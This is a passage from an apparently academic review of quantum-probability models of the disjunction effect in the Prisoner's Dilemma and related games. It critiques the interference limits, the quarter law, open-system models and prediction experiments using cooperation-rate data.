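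Replacing *r* with 1 − *x* and *s* with 1 − *y* gives *u* ≥ *x* + *y* − 1, the lower limit in the disjunction law. Repeating the steps with the defecting amplitudes gives the upper limit.

Even with interference, the cooperation rate when the opponent's move is unknown can be at most the sum of the two rates when it is known. Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in 3% and 16% of games when they knew the move, so the limit is 19%, but they cooperated in 37% when they didn't. The Indiana students' rates with known moves were 9% and 16%, so the limit is 25%, but their rate with unknown moves was 34%. With even odds on the opponent's move, the limits are slightly lower, at 16.4% and 24.5%.

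This limit holds for every Hamiltonian, because the derivation assumes only that deliberation rotates the state. It also holds for any length of deliberation and any initial beliefs. Each player can have a separate *μ*, *γ* and decision time. As long as these stay the same across the three conditions, each player's rates obey the limit, and so do the group averages. Quantum models of this kind were meant to explain violations of the sure-thing principle, but they cannot produce group rates that are enough by themselves to prove a violation.

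This explains part of the poor fit that Busemeyer, Asano and Lu found when they applied the model to the Indiana data. The fitted model predicts cooperation rates of 18% when the other player is known to have defected, 28% when the other player is known to have cooperated, and 35% when the other player's choice is unknown. The observed rates were 9%, 16% and 34%.

The model can produce a 34% cooperation rate in the unknown condition only if its rates for the two informed conditions add up to at least 34%. The observed rates add up to only 25%, so the model must overstate cooperation when the opponent's move is known, understate it when the move is unknown, or both. The fitted model matches the unknown rate and overstates the other two.

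The limit on interference explains only part of the fitted model's error. The best fit the limit allows is 19%, 12% and 31%, which misses each rate by 3 points. The fitted model misses the informed rates by 12 and 9 points, so most of its error comes from the particular Hamiltonian and from having only two adjustable numbers. For Shafir and Tversky's data, the best possible fit would miss each rate by about 6 points.

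Khrennikov (2007), in *Quantum-like model of cognitive decision making and information processing*, found more interference in Prisoner's Dilemma choices than ordinary quantum theory allows, two years before Pothos and Busemeyer published their model. He divided the observed interference by the largest amount that quantum theory allows, which gives a coefficient between −1 and 1 for any ordinary quantum system. For the gamble, the coefficients are −0.44 for playing again and 0.79 for declining. For Shafir and Tversky's game, with even odds on the opponent's move, the coefficient for cooperation is 3.98. The same calculation for the Indiana students gives about 1.8.

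Rather than conclude that the quantum approach fails, Khrennikov proposed a new type of interference, which he called hyperbolic, in which a number whose square is +1 replaces i. Physicists have never observed it in any physical system. Its coefficients can be any size, so the theory also loses a useful feature of quantum probability, an upper limit that experiments can test.

The other option is to drop one of the three conditions. Some later quantum models let the state change differently when the player knows the opponent's move, and Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report that one of them matches the Indiana rates almost exactly. But a modeller who allows this for quantum models must also allow it for classical ones, and a Markov model in which payoffs influence choices less when the opponent's move is unknown then fits just as well. The proof that classical models fail no longer applies, so the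 case for interference would have to depend on which model needs fewer or more plausible changes.

### The quarter law

Pothos and Busemeyer fit *μ* and *γ* to the data. In *Manipulating decision making of typical agents*, Yukalov and Sornette (2014) try to predict the size of the interference without fitting any parameters. In their theory, the probability of choosing an option is the sum of a utility factor and an attraction factor. The utility factor is an ordinary probability that reflects how useful the option is. The attraction factor is the interference term, which they interpret as the effect of emotions and biases. It lies between −1 and 1, and when there are two options, their attraction factors sum to zero.

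They assume that with no prior information every value of the attraction factor is equally likely. The density is then 1/2 across the whole range, and averaging over the positive half gives

∫₀¹ (1/2) *q* d*q* = 1/4

The negative half gives −1/4. They call this the quarter law and use ±0.25 as the typical interference in a group. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they use the positive sign for cooperation because they argue that humans evolved a propensity to cooperate. Shafir and Tversky's informed cooperation rates average 0.095. Rounding this to 0.10 and adding 0.25 gives a predicted rate of 35%. The observed rate was 37%.

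The derivation does not support this striking agreement. The integral counts every negative value of the attraction factor as zero, so it is not the average of the positive values. If every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the positive values average 1/2. Yukalov and Sornette settle the sign before they apply the law, so their assumption implies an interference of 0.5 and a cooperation rate of about 60%.

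The assumption that the attraction factor is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 is doubtful too. A probability can't be negative, so if the utility factor for cooperating is 0.1, the attraction factor can't be below −0.1. Yukalov and Sornette deal with this by setting any sum of the two factors below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1. They point out that several other distributions also give 1/4, but in all of these the attraction factor has an average absolute value of 1/2. If the attraction factor were equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the same integral would give 1/8.

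The quarter law also conflicts with the quantum theory behind it. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu point out that the interference in Yukalov and Sornette's model can't exceed twice the square root of the product of the two paths' probabilities. With even odds on the opponent's move, each path's probability is half the cooperation rate among players told that move. The maximum is 2 × √(0.015 × 0.08) = 0.07 for Shafir and Tversky's data and 2 × √(0.045 × 0.08) = 0.12 for the Indiana data. The law's interference of 0.25 is above both limits, so it comes close to Shafir and Tversky's result only by adding more interference than its own theory permits.

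The next table shows the observed and maximum possible interference in each experiment, assuming even odds on the opponent's move. The figures are percentage points of cooperation or, for the gamble, of declining to play again. The quarter law predicts 25 in every row.

| Experiment | Observed interference | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 27.5 | 6.9 |
| Li and Taplin | 14.5 | 24.0 |
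| Busemeyer and colleagues, Indiana students | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 1.0 | 12.6 |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 10.9 | 24.5 |
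| Two-stage gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 28.0 | 35.7 |

The quarter law's prediction is within 4 points of the observed value for Shafir and Tversky, the Indiana students and the gamble. In the other six rows it is 9 to 24 points too high. Of the three close matches, only the gamble is below the maximum.

Busemeyer, Asano and Lu add that the model takes the informed rates from the data instead of predicting them, and does not explain why interference raises cooperation in some experiments and lowers it in others. Yukalov and Sornette's reason for the positive sign is also weak. A tendency to cooperate should be clearest with an opponent who has already cooperated, but Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated with such opponents in only 16% of games.

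## Models in which deliberation settles instead of oscillating

The choice rates in Pothos and Busemeyer's model never settle, so the modeller has to pick when the player decides. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), in *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, avoid this by using an open-system model, which adds noise or outside influence so that the rates level off. Three groups have built Prisoner's Dilemma models that settle in this way, and all three models produce a disjunction effect. In each, however, most of the effect comes from a part of the dynamics that differs between the informed and unknown conditions, and little or none comes from interference.

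### The density matrix and the master equation

A density matrix can describe a superposition, a mixture, or anything in between, whereas a list of amplitudes can describe only a superposition. For a player with two options, the matrix is a two-by-two table. The diagonal cells hold the probabilities of defecting and cooperating, and the other two cells hold the coherence between the two options.

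A player with amplitudes (1, 1)/√2 for defecting and cooperating has a density matrix with 1/2 in all four cells. If half of a group is sure to defect and the other half is sure to cooperate, the diagonal cells of the group's matrix are still 1/2, but the off-diagonal cells are 0. Interference depends on the off-diagonal cells, and noise shrinks them.

The master equation describes how the density matrix *ρ* changes over time. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo write it as

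d*ρ*/d*t* = −i(1 − *α*)(*Hρ* − *ρH*) + *α* Σ *γ*ₘₙ(*L*ₘₙ*ρL*ₘₙ† − ½*L*ₘₙ†*L*ₘₙ*ρ* − ½*ρL*ₘₙ†*L*ₘₙ)

The first part is Schrödinger's equation written for density matrices, and the second part describes random jumps. The matrix *L*ₘₙ moves the player from state *n* to state *m*, and *γ*ₘₙ is the rate of that jump. The first term in the bracket adds probability to *m*. The other two remove probability from *n* and reduce the coherence. The weight *α* runs from 0, where the state oscillates forever, to 1, where only the jumps remain and the model is an ordinary Markov model.

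Jumps between cooperating and defecting make the state settle. If a player switches from cooperating to defecting at rate 3 and back at rate 1, her probability of defecting approaches 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, whatever it was at the start.

### Drifting between two intentions

*Lifting and Its Application to a Non-Kolmogorovian Model* (Asano and Ohya, 2010) presents the simplest of the three models, in which the player behaves like a reversible chemical reaction. She switches from cooperating to defecting at rate *k* and back at rate *k̃*, so in the long run she cooperates with probability *k̃*/(*k* + *k̃*) and defects with probability *k*/(*k* + *k̃*). *Quantum-like dynamics of decision-making* (Asano, Basieva and colleagues, 2012) developed the approach further. The version that Busemeyer, Asano and Lu describe updates a density matrix in small steps, and its long-run probabilities have the same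 form.

The rates depend on how much the player would gain from four changes that she can imagine. With the payoffs from Shafir and Tversky's example game, these are:

| Imagined change | Player's payoff | Gain | Pulls her towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| From mutual cooperation to exploiting the opponent | 75 to 85 | 10 | defecting |
| From being exploited to mutual defection | 25 to 30 | 5 | defecting |
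| From being exploited to exploiting the opponent | 25 to 85 | 60 | defecting |
| From mutual defection to mutual cooperation | 30 to 75 | 45 | cooperating |

The last two changes would require the opponent to switch moves along with the player, which the player cannot make happen. Asano and Ohya let her consider these changes only to the extent that she is unsure of the opponent's move. If she expects cooperation with probability *p*, the model multiplies the rates of both changes by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 when *p* = 1/2 and 0 when she knows the opponent's move.

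Only the change from mutual defection to mutual cooperation pulls a player towards cooperating, so a player who knows the opponent's move always ends up defecting. Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in 3% and 16% of games in the two conditions where they knew the opponent's move, so the model is wrong there unless it includes another source of cooperation.

The model predicts some cooperation in the unknown condition. The theory requires only that the rates rise with the gains, but we can assume for simplicity that the two are equal. At even odds, the pull towards defecting is then (10 + 5 + 60)/4 = 18.75 and the pull towards cooperating is 45/4 = 11.25, so the player cooperates 11.25/30 = 37.5% of the time. The close match with the students' 37% is a coincidence, because a different rule for the rates would give a different number.

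Asano and Ohya add interference to this calculation by giving each imagined change an amplitude, which is the square root of its rate up to a sign or complex phase, and summing the amplitudes before squaring. Cooperation falls to 21% if the three amplitudes for changing to defection reinforce each other, and rises to 89% if the two small ones oppose the large one. Interference can raise or lower the prediction substantially, but the cooperation itself comes from the extra transition that becomes possible under uncertainty.

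### A quantum walk mixed with a Markov walk

In Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model, the player moves among the four pairs of belief and intention in two ways at once. She compares payoffs, which changes her intention, and she thinks about the opponent's likely move, which changes her belief. A number *φ* sets the share of her effort that goes into the belief.

The player compares payoffs using Duncan Luce's choice rule, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to its payoff raised to the power *λ*. She picks at random when *λ* = 0 and almost always takes the better option when *λ* is very large. The Hamiltonian is a matrix of ones and zeros that connects her two intentions under each belief.

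They fitted the model to the Indiana students' defection rates of 91%, 84% and 66%. For the informed conditions, they set *φ* to 0, because a player who knows the opponent's move does not have to guess it. The best fit was *λ* = 10.495 and *α* = 0.812, which gives defection rates of 91.1% and 83.9%. They then kept these values and raised *φ* until the model matched the unknown condition, at *φ* = 0.898. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu mistakenly describe *α* = 0.812 as a fit to Shafir and Tversky's data.

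The model matches the three rates almost exactly, but it has three adjustable parameters. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo argue that some quantum part is necessary because, at *α* = 1, the predicted defection rate does not depend on *φ*, so thinking harder about the opponent does not change how often a player defects. When *α* is below 1, the rate falls as *φ* rises.

### What the quantum part does to the settled rates

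Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026), in *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, distinguish two kinds of Hamiltonian, which makes it possible to work out what the quantum part contributes. A passive Hamiltonian moves no probability between the options, and the choice rates then follow an ordinary Markov model. An active Hamiltonian does move probability between them and keeps recreating the coherence that noise destroys, so some coherence remains even after the choice rates level off.

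They then work out the settled state for a Hamiltonian that connects two states with strength *Ω* while noise removes the coherence between them at rate *κ*. Once nothing changes any more, the coherence is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. Substituting it into the equations for the probabilities leaves one extra term, a switching rate of

*k* = 2*Ω*²/*κ*

in both directions. In the settled state, the quantum part therefore has the same effect as a classical player who switches at random between the two states.

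The same algebra applies to Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model. Its Hamiltonian has strength 1 − *α* and its noise removes coherence at rate *α*, so *k* = 2 × 0.188²/0.812 = 0.087. The payoffs pull on the player's intention with strength *w* = *α*(1 − *φ*). If *q* is the defection rate that Luce's rule gives by itself, the settled defection rate is

(*wq* + *k*)/(*w* + 2*k*)

This is a weighted average of *q* and 50%, where 50% has the weight 2*k*/(*w* + 2*k*). The fitted values give:

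| Condition | Defection from payoffs alone (*q*) | Pull of the payoffs (*w*) | Weight on 50% | Settled defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent defected | 99.9% | 0.812 | 18% | 91% |
| Told that the opponent cooperated | 91.2% | 0.812 | 18% | 84% |
| Unknown | 99.7% | 0.083 | 68% | 66% |

The formula reproduces all three published rates, so the model makes the same predictions as one in which informed players guess in 18% of games and uninformed players guess in 68%. The quantum part of the model produces the guessing, which becomes dominant when raising *φ* cuts the influence of the payoffs to a tenth. A Markov model with random switching at rate 0.087 would also settle at the published rates, so the data do not require a quantum part. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's classical comparison fails because setting *α* to 1 removes the guessing as well as the coherence.

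Interference between the two beliefs does not affect the final choice either, because the Hamiltonian never connects them and the settled state does not depend on the starting state. A player who begins in a superposition of the two beliefs ends up with the same choice probabilities as one who begins in a mixture.

Like guessing, the model cannot move a rate past 50%, so a version of it for the two-stage gamble could not reach the observed 36%.

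Applying the fitted model to another game is a harder test. With the Indiana values of *λ*, *α* and *φ*, and the payoffs from Shafir and Tversky's example game, the model predicts defection rates of 81% when the opponent is known to have defected, 74% when the opponent is known to have cooperated, and 62% when the move is unknown. Their students' rates were 97%, 84% and 63%. The prediction for the unknown condition is within a point, but the model underestimates defection in the informed conditions by 16 and 10 points. The test is rough because the students' rates are averages over six payoff tables, while the predictions use only one.

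### Cooperation as a stable state

Asano and colleagues also apply their 2026 framework to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their Hamiltonian connects mutual cooperation directly with mutual defection, and they interpret this connection as the player's internal reasoning about the two outcomes. The jumps represent the pull of the payoffs. They argue that strong internal reasoning can override this pull and make cooperation permanent, a result they call a "quantum escape" from the classical equilibrium.

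They do not fit the model to any experiment, and their formula does not support the argument for ordinary payoffs. The extra switching evens out the probabilities of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it raises cooperation only if mutual defection was likelier. But in their model a state with a higher payoff is likelier, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for exploiting the opponent, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and the sensitivity to payoffs (*β* in their notation) is 1. The player then cooperates 27% of the time without the quantum term and 18% of the time with a very strong one.

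Asano and colleagues describe a case in which the transition rates favour mutual defection over mutual cooperation. The quantum term would help in that case, but the case requires utilities that rank mutual defection above mutual cooperation, the reverse of the game's payoffs.

The framework is still useful for identifying when an open-system model is a classical one in different notation. If the Hamiltonian is passive and the jumps satisfy detailed balance, the settled probabilities follow the standard formula, in which each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of *β* times its payoff.

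### A noisy environment with a temperature

*Dynamical free energy based model for quantum decision making* (Tanaka, Umegaki and colleagues, 2022) generates noise with a simulated environment instead of jumps. The method comes from molecular physics, where vibrations disturb the transfer of energy. The environment represents everything that disturbs a decision, such as memories, moods and other people's opinions, and its temperature *T* measures how strong the disturbances are. The state drifts towards the pairs of belief and intention with the highest payoffs, but it spreads more evenly at higher temperatures.

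In the informed conditions, the Hamiltonian contains only the payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0, as above) and a term that lets the player switch her intention. The unknown condition adds Pothos and Busemeyer's coupling matrix, with a strength *δ* of 0.5. Averaged over the simulated deliberation, the player cooperates 22.4% of the time when she knows that the opponent defected, 22.3% when she knows that the opponent cooperated, and 43.7% when she does not know the move. This is a clear disjunction effect, but the informed rates are well above those that Shafir and Tversky observed, and they are nearly equal because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move.

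Tanaka and colleagues also ran the simulation with only the off-diagonal entries of the coupling matrix, which connect the two beliefs and so produce interference. They left out the diagonal entries, which change the payoffs. The player then defected 75.9% of the time in the unknown condition. Interference alone therefore lowered the defection rate by about 2 points, compared with 21 points for the whole matrix.

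Most of the effect comes from the changed payoffs:

| Pair | Payoff in the informed conditions | Payoff in the unknown condition |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 1 | 1.5 |
| DC | 0 | −0.5 |
| CD | 3 | 2.5 |
| CC | 2 | 2.5 |

A player who expects cooperation gains 1 by defecting in the informed condition but nothing in the unknown condition, so we can predict without quantum theory that she will defect less in the unknown condition. If each pair's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/temperature), with the temperature set to 0.5 as in the simulation, the defection rate is 88% in both informed conditions and 53% in the unknown condition.

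The 2-point effect is also fragile. Defecting gains the same amount against either move, so the off-diagonal entries change the player's belief but not her intention. In an isolated state they would not affect the defection rate, so the 2-point effect must come from how the environment disturbs the four pairs.

Tanaka and colleagues conclude that wishful thinking plays a significant role and that interference is also important, but their numbers support the first claim much better than the second.

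### Interference or changed settings

The table compares what each model changes when the player does not know the opponent's move. The last column gives cooperation rates, in percent, when the player knows the opponent defected, when the player knows the opponent cooperated, and when the player does not know the move.

| Model | What changes in the unknown condition | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
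| Asano and Ohya | The player can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation | 0, 0 and anything from 21 to 89 (with rates equal to gains) |
| Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo | *φ* rises from 0 to 0.898 | 9, 16 and 34 |
| Tanaka and colleagues | *δ* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 22, 22 and 44 |

These changes explain how Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model can match the Indiana students' 34% cooperation rate, which exceeds the ceiling on interference. The ceiling applies only when players deliberate the same way in every condition.

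Letting the process change is reasonable, but classical models may do it too, like the Markov model in which payoffs influence uninformed players less. *More Causes Less Effect* recommends noisy quantum equations because they stabilise opinions, but allows that a more elaborate classical equation could apparently also be built. *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect* (2022) proposes a classical model for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

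Of the three, Asano and Ohya's model arguably comes closest to predicting the change instead of assuming it. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) follows from the player's uncertainty, so modelers don't have to choose a new value for the unknown condition. The model also implies that cooperation falls gradually as a player becomes surer of the opponent's move. If rates equal gains and there is no interference, a player who is 90% sure that the opponent will cooperate would cooperate 23% of the time, compared with 37.5% at even odds.

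### Decision times

Choice rates could distinguish a model that oscillates from one that settles only if they are measured at several moments. In Pothos and Busemeyer's fitted model, a player who knows the opponent has defected also defects 84% of the time after three seconds, but only 54% after four. In Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model, the defection rate in the same situation rises from 50% to 91% and stays there.

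The settling models are less specific about when people decide. A standard measure of how fast they settle is the relaxation time, in which the slowest part of the change shrinks to about 37% of its original size. Asano and colleagues suggest that people stop deliberating at around this time. If so, Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo's model would fit the Indiana data poorly, because its informed player defects only 81% of the time at the relaxation time, instead of 91%. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo warn that the relaxation time may not be the decision time, which probably varies from trial to trial.

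With the fitted values, the relaxation time is about 1.8 times as long in the unknown condition as in the informed conditions, because the payoffs have less influence. If decision times follow relaxation times, the model predicts that players who don't know the opponent's move will take nearly twice as long to choose. If they were guessing to save effort, they would more likely choose faster.

Asano and colleagues propose looking for "cognitive beats", in which oscillations slowly grow and fade because two frequencies are close together. A four-state Markov model can oscillate at only one frequency, so it cannot produce beats, while a four-state open-system model can have up to seven frequencies. But beats would not prove that deliberation is quantum-like, because a five-state Markov model can have two frequencies, and nobody knows how many states a deliberating player passes through.

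Asano and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze fluctuated less and less as they approached a decision, as an open-system model would predict. That study did not use the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Asano and colleagues say its sample was too small and its measurements too coarse to detect beats.

Most research on decision times in the Prisoner's Dilemma has not tested whether a player's inclination settles or oscillates. Maeda et al. (2023) describe the intuitive cooperation model, which assumes that more cooperative people decide faster. This pattern would not favour either kind of quantum model. Players in both models start evenly split and mostly end up defecting, so quick choices can be more cooperative than slow ones. Comparing fast and slow players also means comparing different people. To trace how one player's inclination changes, experimenters would have to assign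 decision times, including times long enough for the inclination to swing back in the oscillating model.

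## What happens when players must predict, promise or act first

In a quantum model, answering a question projects the player's state, just as receiving information does. Asking a player to predict her opponent's move may therefore change her own choice, even though the question gives her no new information. Four research groups have added such a question to the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game, and each found that it changed how often people cooperated.

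### Asking instead of telling

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that telling a player the opponent's move is an intervention. This objection does not apply when players predict the move, because the experimenter tells them nothing. If players who make a prediction only report an expectation they already have, they should cooperate as often as players who don't make one.

The test is also stricter. In the earlier experiments, nobody knew how likely the uninformed players thought cooperation was, so the law of total probability allowed the uninformed players' rate to fall anywhere between the two informed rates. Here the players' own predictions supply the weights for averaging the two informed rates, so the law predicts a single value.

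The remaining assumption is that the question does not change the player's state of mind. Classical probability does not guarantee this, and a question that makes a player think about her opponent for the first time would change her state of mind.

*The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999) compared players who only chose a move with players who first predicted their opponent's move. In one experiment, 77.5% cooperated without predicting and 55% cooperated after predicting. In a second experiment with different payoffs, the rates were 62.5% and 42.5%. Croson also found evidence of a disjunction effect in an asymmetric version of the game and in a game that is not a dilemma.

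Busemeyer, Asano and Lu give the correlation between predictions and choices, which was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. Combined with the share of players who predicted cooperation (45% and 42%), this implies the following cooperation rates:

| Experiment | Predicted cooperation | Predicted defection | Made no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croson's first | 81% | 33% | 77.5% |
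| Croson's second | 60% | 30% | 62.5% |

In the first experiment, the rate without a prediction (77.5%) lies between the other two (81% and 33%), so there is no disjunction effect in the usual sense. The rates still conflict with the law of total probability, because about 92% of players would have to expect cooperation for the weighted average to be 77.5%, but only 45% of those asked said they did.

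A quantum model needs interference of 22.5 points to fit the first experiment and 20 points to fit the second. The players' answers limit interference to about 35 and 42 points respectively, so both values are within the limit, unlike the value for Shafir and Tversky's data.

The table also shows that most players who predicted cooperation cooperated, whereas Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in only 16% of games when they knew that the opponent had cooperated. Pothos and Busemeyer's model projects both kinds of player onto the same state, so with the same payoffs it must give both the same cooperation rate. A classical explanation is that cooperative people tend to expect cooperation from others, so players who predict it are more cooperative than average, while those who are told about it need not be. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the payoffs and the number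 of games.

### Acting before predicting

Tesař (2020), in *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the disjunction effect*, had people play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma online for real money, knowing nothing about their opponents. Some players predicted their opponent's choice before making their own, and others chose first. Of the 77 who chose first, 65% cooperated, compared with 42% of the 69 who predicted first (*p* = 0.006). The order may also have affected the predictions. Among players who predicted first, 39% expected cooperation, compared with 52% of those who had already chosen, but this difference was not significant.

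Tesař thinks the result reverses a common account of social norms, in which selfish players need a norm to make them cooperate. These players were fairly cooperative when they considered only their own choice, and thinking about other people's selfishness made them less cooperative.

### A model with two amplitudes

Tesař's model is the smaller of the two kinds described earlier, with only two amplitudes in total. Let *a* be the amplitude for expecting cooperation and *b* the amplitude for expecting defection. To choose a move, the player rotates her state from beliefs to actions with this matrix:

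| | Expects cooperation | Expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
| **Defects** | *u*₃ | *u*₄ |

A player whom nobody asks adds the two paths to cooperation before squaring:

P(cooperate) = |*u*₁*a* + *u*₂*b*|² = |*u*₁|²|*a*|² + |*u*₂|²|*b*|² + interference

If a player first predicts her opponent's move, the prediction projects her state onto one of the two beliefs. She then cooperates with probability |*u*₁|² if she predicted cooperation and |*u*₂|² if she predicted defection, and the interference disappears.

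The amplitudes are adjustable, but the model makes two predictions that hold whatever their values. One is double stochasticity, which makes |*u*₂|² equal to |*u*₃|²:

P(cooperate, given that she predicts defection) = P(defect, given that she predicts cooperation)

The other is the question-order equality, often called the QQ equality:

P(cooperates, then predicts defection) + P(defects, then predicts cooperation) = P(predicts defection, then cooperates) + P(predicts cooperation, then defects)

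In words, a player's two answers are equally likely to disagree in either order. To prove this, let *P* be the projection for "predicts cooperation" and *Q* the projection for "cooperates". The opposite answers have the projections 1 − *P* and 1 − *Q*. The probability of predicting cooperation and then cooperating is the squared length of *QPψ*, which equals *ψ*†*PQPψ*, where *ψ*† is the state written as a row with i replaced by −i. The probability that the two answers agree therefore depends on the matrix

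*PQP* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*

Multiplying out gives the right-hand side, because applying a projection twice is the same as applying it once. Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the answers agree equally often in both orders. The proof works for any number of amplitudes, so Pothos and Busemeyer's model makes the same prediction.

Tesař's data are consistent with both predictions. Of the players who predicted defection, 29% cooperated, and of those who predicted cooperation, 37% defected. The two answers disagreed for 36% of the players who chose first and 32% of those who predicted first (*p* = 0.57). With so few players, the test would usually miss even a true difference of 10 points between the two orders. Shafir and Tversky's data violate double stochasticity, with corresponding rates of 3% and 84%.

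A simple classical rule reproduces this model's predictions for Tesař's experiment. Under this rule, a player answers whichever question comes first, then gives a matching answer to the second 66% of the time. The next table compares the rule's predictions with the observed percentages of players.

| The player's two answers | Chose first, observed | Chose first, rule | Predicted first, observed | Predicted first, rule |
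|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, expects cooperation | 40.3 | 42.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |
| Cooperates, expects defection | 24.7 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Defects, expects cooperation | 11.7 | 12.0 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Defects, expects defection | 23.4 | 23.1 | 43.5 | 40.0 |

The rule has three adjustable numbers: the two rates for the first answer and the matching rate. The quantum model also has three, because it replaces one of those rates with the phase that determines the interference. It adds only a limit on the cooperation rate without a prediction. If 39% of players predict cooperation and 66% give matching answers, that rate must lie between 0.3% and 93%, which excludes very little.

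The model needs complex amplitudes to match the observed cooperation rate of 65%. Tesař explains it with a simplified version that uses only real amplitudes, so that the states can be drawn as arrows. In that version the interference always takes its largest possible value, and the cooperation rate would be either 93% or 0.3%. The model gives every player the same starting state, although Tesař found that women and men played differently.

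### A game in which prediction raises cooperation

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. If the first mover defects, the game ends and both get 10. If she cooperates, the second mover can cooperate, which gives both 14, or defect and get 17, leaving the first mover with 7.

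Everyone chose a move for both roles, starting with the second mover's, and learned only at the end which role counted. Of the 40 people who went straight on to the first mover's choice, 27.5% cooperated. Of the 60 who first estimated how many of the nine other people in their session would cooperate as second movers, 55% cooperated. The experimenters told another 60 the true number, and 56.7% cooperated. Asking for an estimate therefore doubled the rate of cooperation, while in Croson's and Tesař's experiments it lowered the rate by 20 to 23 percentage points.

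Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report Blanco and colleagues' explanation that the best reply differs between the games. In a simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the opponent does. In the sequential game, if the second mover cooperates with probability *q*, a first mover who cooperates earns 14*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + 7*q* on average. This exceeds the sure 10 from defecting when *q* is above 3/7, or 43%. A first mover who expects at least four of the nine others to cooperate should therefore cooperate.

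*A quantum-like model for complementarity of preferences and beliefs in dilemma games* (Denolf, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the individual answers in a table, and they fit this well. All 17 players who expected three or fewer cooperators defected, and 33 of the 43 who expected four or more cooperated. (The table labels the defectors as cooperators, but its totals and the fitted formula show which is which.) So 50 of the 60 players chose the move that paid more by their own estimate.

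This suggests a classical account of both results, in which the question prompts people to think about the other player. They then realize that defection earns more in the simultaneous game and that cooperation probably earns more in the sequential one. Denolf and colleagues similarly write that being asked puts a player into a more "reasoned" state.

This account requires that many people do not think about the other player unless someone asks. Suppose that some of the unasked players ignore the other player and the rest choose as the asked players do. Then at least half of the unasked players in Blanco and colleagues' experiment would have to ignore the other player, and all of those who did would have to defect. In Croson's first experiment, at least half would also have to ignore the other player, but all of those who did would have to cooperate. The difference is plausible, since defecting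 gives a first mover exactly 10 whatever the other player would have done, while in a simultaneous game the payoff from either move depends on the other player's choice. But this explanation is an addition to the account.

Best replies also cannot fully explain what players do after predicting. In Croson's first experiment, 81% of the players who predicted cooperation went on to cooperate, although defecting would have paid them more. Being asked for a prediction may instead lead people to match their own move to it. In all four experiments by Croson, Tesař, and Blanco and colleagues, between 39% and 51% of predictions were for cooperation, and between 42% and 55% of the players who were asked then cooperated. Without the question, cooperation rates ranged from 27.5% to 77.5%. Matching would therefore lower a high cooperation rate and raise a low one, in any game.

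An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a prediction to a simultaneous game in which few people cooperate without one. Shafir and Tversky's students cooperated in 37% of games when they did not know the opponent's move. That rate should fall if predicting leads people to the best reply, and rise to a little under 50% if it leads them to match their prediction.

Pothos and Busemeyer's model has difficulty with the sequential game, where defecting gains 3 if the second mover would defect and cooperating gains 4 if the second mover would cooperate. If the two gains were equal, swapping "defect" and "cooperate" in both beliefs and actions would leave the Hamiltonian and the uninformed starting state unchanged, so a player who wasn't asked for a prediction would cooperate half the time. The same swap would turn the state after predicting defection into the state after predicting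 cooperation, so the cooperation rates after the two predictions would add up to 100%. With even beliefs, players who were asked for a prediction would therefore also cooperate 50% of the time, whatever the strength of the coupling. Any effect of asking must come from the small difference between 3 and 4, while the observed effect is 27.5 points.

### Ten beliefs in one plane

Denolf and colleagues built a model for this experiment. A player can give any of ten answers, from zero to nine cooperators, and quantum theory normally gives each answer a direction perpendicular to the others. With the two moves included, a model built that way would need 100 amplitudes, 99 of them free to vary, to describe 160 people.

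They therefore put all ten beliefs into a single plane. "Nobody cooperates" and "all nine cooperate" are perpendicular, and the other eight directions lie between them at steps of 10 degrees. After an estimate of *i* cooperators, the player's state points in that direction, and she cooperates as first mover with probability

sin²(*β* + *i* × 10°)

The angle *β* is the only adjustable number in this formula, and its best value is about 3 degrees. The model then gives 47% cooperation among players who expect four cooperators and 80% among those who expect six. The observed rates were 50% (6 of 12) and 89% (8 of 9).

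The model explains the estimates less well. Second movers who cooperated expected 6.2 cooperators on average, while those who defected expected 2.8. The model represents this tendency to expect others to behave like oneself with a second angle. At the best-fitting value of this angle, it predicts that a quarter of the second-move cooperators would expect all nine others to cooperate, but only 3 out of 32 did. Denolf and colleagues still consider the fit acceptable (*p* = 0.07).

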